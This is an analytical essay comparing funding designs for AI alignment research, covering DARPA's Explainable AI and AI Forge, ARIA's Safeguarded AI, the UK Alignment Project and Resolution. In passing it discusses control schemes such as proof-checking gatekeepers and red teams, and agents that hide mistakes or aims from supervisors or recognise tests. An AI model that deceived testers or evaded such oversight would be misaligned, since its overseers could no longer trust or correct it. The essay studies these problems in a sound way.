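The premise about joining fields also has some support. Oregon State's teams borrowed a review procedure from the US Army and used it to help game players find an AI's flaws. A machine learning group on its own would probably not have thought of this. An open call for grants also attracts distant fields, but grantees who never meet may learn little from each other, and a good broker would make sure they met.

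Outside evaluation is valuable when it happens. In the Moment's outside evaluator, CACI, tested the rival systems on the same scenarios, whereas Explainable AI dropped its common tests partway through. But even a diligent evaluator works for the program and measures what the program has defined as success, so CACI asked medics about the AI but not patients.

Explainable AI's managers were willing to stop weak research, and let the psychology team give up on a computational model of explanation that was proving too hard. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) describes equivalent powers at ARPA-E, the energy agency, whose staff can abandon, shrink or expand a project. ARPA-E's managers don't seem to have been especially ruthless. In the 2024 data, the average project lasted 2.7 years instead of the planned 2.2, and its award grew from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

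How much this power is worth depends on whether anyone can recognize a weak project early. Suppose a manager funds 100 lines of research, of which ten would eventually work, and reviews them halfway through. The numbers are invented:

| | Good lines that look promising | Bad lines that look promising | Success rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative review | 6 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 25% |
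| Uninformative review | 2 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 10% |

If the review is informative, the manager loses four good lines but frees more than three-quarters of the remaining money for something better. The manager loses eight good lines if the review is uninformative, and the portfolio is no better than before. Reviews of battery research are probably fairly informative, because a test can show whether a cell holds its charge. Reviews of theories about how a network acquires its goals seem less informative.

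### The argument against

Critics can offer five premises of their own:

1. Goals that a funder fixes at the start age quickly when AI changes within months.
2. A military customer selects problems of use and neglects misaligned aims.
3. Teams and tools lose their keeper when the program ends.
4. Work that someone can measure within four years crowds out work that takes longer to assess.
5. Foundational questions have no agreed milestones.

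One would conclude that these programs produce competent work on problems that are losing relevance or that matter less than the ones they leave out.

A program's goals can become outdated, as Explainable AI's did when language models overtook it soon after it ended. A manager can respond by changing the program's direction, as DARPA did when it added cybersecurity to In the Moment, or by funding shorter projects, such as AI Forge's one-year projects. But adding cybersecurity applied an existing method to a new area. Changing the research question is much harder once a dozen teams have hired people to answer the old one.

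DARPA's six questions for an explainable machine did not include whether it was pursuing a goal other than its user's. The best defense of mission-driven funding here is that a military customer will care about misaligned goals as soon as they cause problems in use, and the recent behavior of AI models in cybersecurity tests is a problem of that kind. But the research should begin years before a customer notices the problem.

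Tools can lose their maintainer when a program ends, which is a real problem but fairly cheap to fix. The Explainable AI toolkit survived because the Pentagon's AI office paid for its upkeep. A one-year award covering that toolkit and one other came to about 3% of the Explainable AI program's planned cost. DARPA could set aside that share at the start of every program, which would be safer than hoping for a later customer.

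In the Moment measured whether medics trusted an AI, not whether it deserved their trust, a clear case of choosing the easier measurement. But things that seem unmeasurable sometimes just lack a test. In 2018, three years before Explainable AI ended, Petsiuk and colleagues used some DARPA funding to publish a way to score the faithfulness of saliency maps. The program could have adopted it for image classifiers. A manager who worries about crowding out can fund better measures first.

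The premise about milestones is harder to answer. Two years after ASIMOV began, DARPA had published no agreed levels of ethical readiness, and philosophers have disagreed about the underlying questions for far longer. Defenders can point out that theory produces proofs, which others can check. But a proof only establishes that a system meets a definition, and someone still has to find a definition of "safe" worth meeting.

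The strongest objections to funding alignment research this way are that goals become outdated and milestones are lacking. A better-designed program could address most of the other objections, for instance by choosing a civilian customer or reserving money for maintenance.

### Safeguarded AI and its changes of course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), modeled on DARPA, has no military customer. Its £59 million program, Safeguarded AI, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

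The original plan was to let powerful AI act in critical settings only through a "gatekeeper" that demanded mathematical evidence of safety. Engineers would build a model of the part of the world in which the AI acts, such as an electricity grid. They would write down which outcomes were acceptable, and the system would have to supply a certificate, or checkable proof, that its actions stayed within those limits. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan of May 2026, mentions one form such a limit could take, which in symbols is roughly

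$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{the AI acts}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{the AI does nothing}) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the extra risk that people are willing to accept. Checking a certificate can be far easier than finding it, so an untrusted AI could do the searching while a small trusted program did the checking. The guarantee is only as good as the model. If the engineers left storms out of the grid model, the proof would say nothing about storms.

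ARIA had set aside £18 million for a single nonprofit that would develop the machine learning for this. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months on full proposals, but canceled the track in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), program director David Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills without ARIA's help. He had already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. A colleague suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed during a call soon afterward.

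The £18 million went to the program's tools for mathematical proof, and ARIA says existing contracts for those tools did not change. Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who became a technical adviser. ARIA also gave up on building an international consensus around the gatekeeper, because Ammann says this consensus had become less likely to arrive in time. The program now aims to make society more resilient, and it has moved its first applications from areas such as energy networks and clinical trials to cybersecurity.

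The new cybersecurity work has an unusually strict evaluation. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, funded teams build software components with machine-checked proofs of their security in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each component. DARPA's HACMS program is a good precedent. About a decade ago, its teams proved important properties of software for real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people, and the verified parts withstood sustained attacks. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, was ARIA's incoming chief executive at the time of the pivot.

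ARIA changed course impressively fast, which eases much of the worry that a program's goals will become outdated. Few funders would cancel nearly a third of a program's budget because circumstances had changed, and the bet that AI would get good at proofs unaided looks sound. But the teams that had spent months on their proposals lost out.

The program's subject also shifted, from keeping powerful AI within safe limits to mainly using AI to prove that other systems, such as firewalls, are secure. This work is useful and may limit the damage a misaligned AI could do, but it does not make the AI better aligned. Dalrymple explained the new applications by saying that AI may change society soon, so the program needed results earlier, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. Dalrymple also wanted tools that would let people properly oversee AI systems as they carry out long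 research tasks on their own, which keeps some connection to the original aim. But the need for early results suggests that a short deadline can be enough to pull a program toward problems with quick, measurable answers, even without a military customer.

Ammann's list of open questions includes whether alignment methods will keep working as AI improves and whether the leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030". The program therefore partly depends on alignment progress that others will have to make. The list also includes the upkeep of the tools after 2027. ARIA had committed all the money for tools by May 2026, but there seems to be no finished demonstration yet, so it is too early to say whether the changes helped.

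### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tried a different design. Its Alignment Project makes many separate grants without tying them to one goal or manager. The project opened in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

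UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7% of the applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and an even split would have given each project £450,000.

Several of the projects ask questions that DARPA's programs never reached:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its researchers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of hidden aims.
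- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying what an AI should remember and what it should forget, since designers can control this in a machine but not in a person.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. They hope to predict which of many possible solutions a network will settle on, and perhaps to steer it toward safer ones.

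UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asks for clear deliverables and a timeline, and the fund pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on their milestones. This protects public money, but a small nonprofit has to cover the first month's salaries itself, and a theorist has to set milestones for work that may have no natural ones. Each shortlisted applicant had four weeks with an expert who helped improve the proposal, and a panel that excluded those experts then assessed it.

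The grants are less than a year old, so one can judge only the selection, which brought in the range of fields the institute wanted. Continuity has already become a problem. In February, AISI said that a second round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar program in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. In the meantime, the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and other members of the team that ran the fund had left to start a research organization, so even a fund with no fixed end can lose the people who run it as easily as a DARPA program does.

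### Long grants and company laboratories

The best-known evidence for patient funding comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which backs people for years and tolerates early failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) found that the institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists on ordinary federal health grants. But these scientists already had excellent records, and alignment is a younger field with fewer people whose past work would justify that much trust.

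Irving's organization, Resolution, tests whether a large and loosely conditioned grant can work in alignment. In July 2026 it announced $160 million from the charity Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest grant for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, the grant is more than four times that fund's first round and about twice the budget of Safeguarded AI. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of it depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. Neither condition concerns research results. The funding decision took six weeks from the first conversation.

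Resolution wants theoretical reasons to expect that an AI that behaves well in tests will also behave well elsewhere. It plans to pursue several approaches at once and admits that all of them could fail. Its founders argue for a single organization because separate groups might exchange ideas only every six months, which allows very few exchanges if superintelligence arrives within a few years. This is close to Fuchs's argument for brokers, except that Resolution would employ the researchers itself.

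Relying on one organization with one main funder also concentrates risk. Resolution acknowledges that it may draw experienced people away from other new groups, and that it doesn't plan to train researchers who still need much mentoring. If researchers expect their field to need new ideas for decades, they would want someone to fund that training.

Company laboratories have direct access to the newest models and to records of how they were trained, which all these outsiders lack. They can also put a finding to use within weeks. Resolution's founders chose not to join one. They believe that safety research in the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that urgent work on the next model pulls people away from slower research. They also think it is easier to raise an alarm from outside. They were recruiting when they wrote this, so they had reason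 to stress the companies' faults. But OpenAI made a similar point in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* when it gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million. It wrote that no single organization could make advanced AI safe and that it wanted to support approaches from outside the leading laboratories.

### Which funding for which problem?

There is too little evidence to rank these designs overall, and a sensible funder would use several. The matches below are judgments based on the cases above, and they depend mainly on how soon anyone can tell whether the research is working.

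| Alignment problem | Suitable funding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does an explanation report what caused a model's output? | a program of three or four years, with shared tasks and an outside evaluator | researchers can change the supposed cause and see what happens, so a midterm review is informative |
| Does critical software withstand attacks by capable AI? | short cycles with a red team, as in Safeguarded AI | attackers expose failures within weeks, and the threat changes quickly |
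| Whose values should an AI follow when experts disagree? | independent grants, with affected people among the judges | an agency that plans to use the AI has a stake in the answer |
| Is a new model hiding its aims from testers? | company laboratories, plus outside evaluators with access and their own budget | the work needs the newest models, but their developer would prefer good news |
| Why does training produce one set of aims and not another? | long grants to people or institutions | nobody can yet name a milestone that separates a slow success from a dead end |
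| Can economics or another distant field supply new methods? | many small grants through an open call, with regular meetings | a small grant is a cheap way to try an idea that no manager would have thought of |
| Who maintains the tests and tools? | a permanent budget at a public institute or testing office | the work has no end date and earns researchers little credit |

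## How does AI Forge differ from the earlier programs?

AI Forge, which DARPA launched in June 2026, gives university teams one year to work on a problem, whereas Explainable AI gave its teams four. DARPA plans to rewrite the list of problems every six months. In the first list, it asked for evidence that an explanation accurately describes the model, which it had not required in 2016. The program has no published results yet, so it can be judged mostly on its design.

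### An instruction from the White House

The idea for AI Forge came from the White House, whereas ideas for DARPA programs usually come from the agency's own managers. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". A month earlier, *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) had called for research on similar problems so that governments and companies could rely on AI tools.

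In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies (those developing the most advanced models) and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies. On June 1, it published *AI Forge* (2026), a report with 15 research challenges based on the workshop, and *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for US universities to describe what they could contribute.

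DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the federal AI standards center. The center took part in the launch as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It also leads the government's unclassified tests of whether commercial AI systems pose national security risks.

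DARPA argues that companies neglect these challenges because solving them has no immediate commercial payoff. This is more convincing for some challenges than for others. Few companies need an agent that can work across several levels of secrecy without leaking data between them. But the leading AI companies already do a lot of interpretability research because they want to know what their own models are doing. DARPA says it will complement that work rather than duplicate it.

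### Projects, money and partners

AI Forge calls its projects Project Ventures. According to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, which operates the program's website, a university applies with a five-page abstract. A governing council invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that runs the forum of participants, negotiates the contracts. After 12 months, each team demonstrates its results to the council.

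| | Explainable AI | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a team's work | four years | 12 months |
| Money per team | about $0.8–2 million a year | up to $1.5 million in the first cycle |
| Goals | set in 2016 | revised every six months |
| Who picks the teams | the program manager | a council led by DARPA and NSF |
| Who can lead a project | companies, universities and other laboratories | US universities and military academies |
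| Models | mostly built or adapted by the teams | commercial models, through the cloud |

An AI Forge team can therefore spend money about as fast as an Explainable AI team did, but for a quarter of the time. DARPA had told universities in June to expect $750,000 to $3 million or more per project.

In *Frontier AI for National Security*, the program manager, Marge (2026), shows the AI companies as a scientific advisory board. They provide computing power, credits for using their models and staff to work with the teams, and they advise on the challenges and on which projects to choose. In return they get intellectual property, early software, possible recruits and help with clearances for secure facilities.

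This gives the companies a conflict of interest. A good project might show that a company's agent hides its mistakes from the people supervising it, and that company could prefer to see a different project funded. It helps that the council makes the final decision. DARPA also wants teams to release their work under permissive open-source licenses such as Apache 2.0, which would prevent a company from keeping an unwelcome finding to itself.

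AI Forge also has possible customers from the start. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and the Chief Digital and AI Office. That last office became the main customer for the Explainable AI toolkit, but the Explainable AI program had no such customer when it began. GAO's audit suggests that early demand helps results reach users.

### From explanations to causes

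The June report lists five challenges in each of three areas, or thrusts. The control thrust covers ways to keep AI systems acting as their operators intend, from training through use in the field. The robustness thrust covers deliberate attacks, including some that DARPA's earlier GARD program studied. The interpretability thrust is the closest to the Explainable AI program, which aimed to help users understand, appropriately trust and manage their AI systems.

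DARPA now wants to know which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision and how they will behave under stress. It criticizes many current methods for offering only correlations, such as "this feature mattered". In the invented warehouse example, the system outlined the crates but was responding to one camera. A causal test would disable the parts of the network that respond to crates and check whether the alerts stopped.

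Bau's group, which DARPA has funded, did experiments like this on image networks during the Explainable AI program. DARPA now asks for such experiments, and on much larger models. It also wants operators to be able to predict a model's behavior from the results. That may be too much to achieve in one year, since the tools Karvonen and colleagues tested did not improve predictions.

Another challenge concerns failures that appear only after a long series of steps, when investigators have no access to the model's internals. Suppose an agent that plans deliveries misreads a message on Monday and sends a convoy to the wrong depot on Friday. Investigators could rerun the task many times, with and without the misreading, and calculate

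$$\text{effect of step } k = P(\text{failure}) - P(\text{failure} \mid do(\text{correct step } k))$$

If the agent fails in nine of ten unchanged reruns and in two of ten with the misreading corrected, the misreading raised the risk of failure by about 70 percentage points. However, testing each step of a 200-step task ten times would take 2,000 reruns. The calculation can also miss a cause. If the agent made two mistakes and either alone would have sent the convoy astray, correcting just one doesn't prevent the failure. Investigators can also rerun only a simulation of a real week, so they need a good record of what happened. DARPA asks for tools that keep such records and monitor for failures continuously.

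AI Forge differs most from DARPA's 2016 approach in its challenge on automated explanations. DARPA warns that software that writes explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and make people trust a system too much, so it wants the explanations checked continuously. In 2016, it told bidders that an explanation only needed to give an understandable rationale.

DARPA also wants these explanations tailored to different users, which makes them harder to check. A commander may get one sentence where an engineer gets a page, and that sentence will leave out some causes. Someone has to decide which omissions are acceptable, but the report doesn't specify a test for this or a passing score.

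For agents, DARPA wants operators to be able to trace how a system forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory. One suggestion is to look for behavioral "fingerprints", patterns that identify a common kind of failure or link odd behavior to a particular part of the model's training. The 2016 call had a simpler version of this, in which an operator reviewed a simulated vehicle's choices after a mission. Oregon State's state machines would not handle a modern agent's range of actions, but such an agent often writes its plans and notes in ordinary language that people can read. However, Young's tests showed that this kind of writing can leave out what influenced the model.

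The last interpretability challenge is how to judge AI systems for science once they know more than human experts. Nothing in the 2016 goals corresponds to it. DARPA assumed then that the user was the expert on the subject and that only the machine needed explaining. It now wants packages of evidence that combine human and AI judgments, and ways to test the automated judges, which is more about checking results than interpreting a model.

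### Goals that differ from the operator's

The June report also names misaligned goals as a risk, which DARPA's original questions for an explainable machine did not. It attributes many AI failures to *goal misspecification*, in which the training objective doesn't capture what people want, or to *goal misgeneralization*, which it defines as a learned ability that fails badly in a new situation.

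That second definition leaves out the most worrying part, which is that the system remains capable while pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers generally use the term for this kind of failure. Suppose a patrol robot learns to return to base, and a flag flies over the base throughout training. If someone moves the flag, the robot may drive skillfully to the flag instead of the base. A monitor that checks for clumsy or confused behavior would not detect this failure.

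Elsewhere in the report, DARPA does describe agents whose learned goals diverge from the operator's intent. It also wants testers to probe for deception and to account for agents that recognize when they are being tested.

### The second list

The program's second list of challenges was online by late November 2026. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, it has nine challenges in place of fifteen, and a new thrust called AI assurance:

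| Thrust | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 challenges | predicting failures as they emerge; establishing what caused them |
| Control | 5 challenges | enforcing limits on agents; verifying that people can still steer them when conditions change; controlling AI that does research on its own |
| Robustness | 5 challenges | protecting missions from adaptive attackers; keeping AI secure and available after an attack |
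| Assurance | none | verifying scientific results beyond human expertise; keeping the case for trusting a system up to date |

Moving scientific results to assurance makes sense because they never fit well under interpretability. Losing the separate challenge on automated explanations is more troubling. Faithfulness may still matter in the work on causes, since a false account of a failure would not help anyone fix it, but a team that wants to build explanations for operators no longer has an obvious place to apply. Interpretability now looks more like accident investigation than like the help with everyday decisions that DARPA promised analysts in 2016.

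### What a year leaves out

The six-month revisions are a reasonable way to keep goals from becoming outdated, since DARPA can drop a question before paying many people to answer it. The cloud access addresses another old weakness, because few universities could afford to experiment on the largest models.

But cloud access may not be enough for the causal work. Credits for a commercial model usually let a researcher only send prompts and read the answers. Switching off part of a network requires its weights or special access from the company. Without that, a team would have to use an open-weight model and hope that its findings also apply to the commercial one. Cloud access suits the challenge on long-run failures much better, because that challenge assumes no access to the model's internals.

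Frequent revisions also create problems for researchers. If DARPA keeps to its schedule, it will have changed the list twice by the time a 12-month project ends. A team could do well and still find that its work doesn't fit the next call. Universities that lose in one cycle can submit a revised proposal in another, but only if it fits the new challenges.

One year is especially short for experiments with people. Explainable AI's teams had their first formal evaluations months after an AI Forge project would have ended. Their user studies also needed two rounds of approval, and In the Moment's researchers needed several studies to find the effect they were looking for.

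An AI Forge team could run a quick study with online workers, but it would struggle to build a tool, recruit analysts to test it, fix it and test it again. The June report calls for "mission-relevant benchmarks" and does not require user experiments. This makes projects easier to finish on time, but one could produce a faithful explanation that no operator can use. In 2016, DARPA risked the opposite mistake, usable explanations that were not faithful.

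DARPA could fix this fairly cheaply by giving the best projects a second year for trials with their intended users. Marge presents the six-month cycles as a remedy for "multi-year, rigid" government procurement, but a long experiment is different from a slow purchasing process.

### Who can apply

Each university may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If a university submits several, Riverside Research considers only the first that meets the rules. The limit keeps the number of proposals manageable and stops a few famous universities from flooding the competition. But a university with four strong alignment groups still gets only one entry, and its administrators have to choose among the groups before any outside expert has seen their ideas. Researchers may, however, join any number of proposals led by other universities.

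Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part, and someone on an H-1B work visa can be the technical lead. Every foreign participant, including permanent residents, has to file a separate form and justification and get approval before the pitch stage. National laboratories can't take part, and independent nonprofits can't lead.

These rules exclude much of the field. Britain's Alignment Project drew applicants from many countries, and DARPA hired an Australian university and the Swedish company Saab for ASIMOV. A citizenship rule would be easier to defend for secret work, but AI Forge's projects are fundamental research. DARPA also wants the results to be open source, so foreign researchers will be able to read and use them.

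### Reactions and results so far

Alignment researchers have said little about AI Forge in public. The main reaction seems to be *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on LessWrong, a forum many of them read. The post shares Marge's launch letter and welcomes the program as "a crucial step" toward getting alignment research into government and military use. That hope concerns adoption, where DARPA's earlier programs were weakest. The post came out with the June announcement, too early to address the $1.5 million cap or the limit of one abstract per university.

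On its *AI Forge* web page, DARPA reports nearly 130 responses to the June request and presents them as proof of nationwide demand, although responding took a university only some paperwork and could lead to a grant. DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. If all 129 institutions listed on the program's site entered a cycle and ten won, the success rate would be about 8%. The projects would cost at most $15 million, excluding computing costs, which is a little less than DARPA spent on Explainable AI in fiscal year 2018.

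By late August 2026, the first cycle had closed to applications, and the site listed no active projects or published outcomes. DARPA's page listed no projects in October either. In late November, the site's information for universities still gave October 23 as the date when the next schedule would appear. As of early December, there seems to be no public list of winners, no figure for money spent and no research result.
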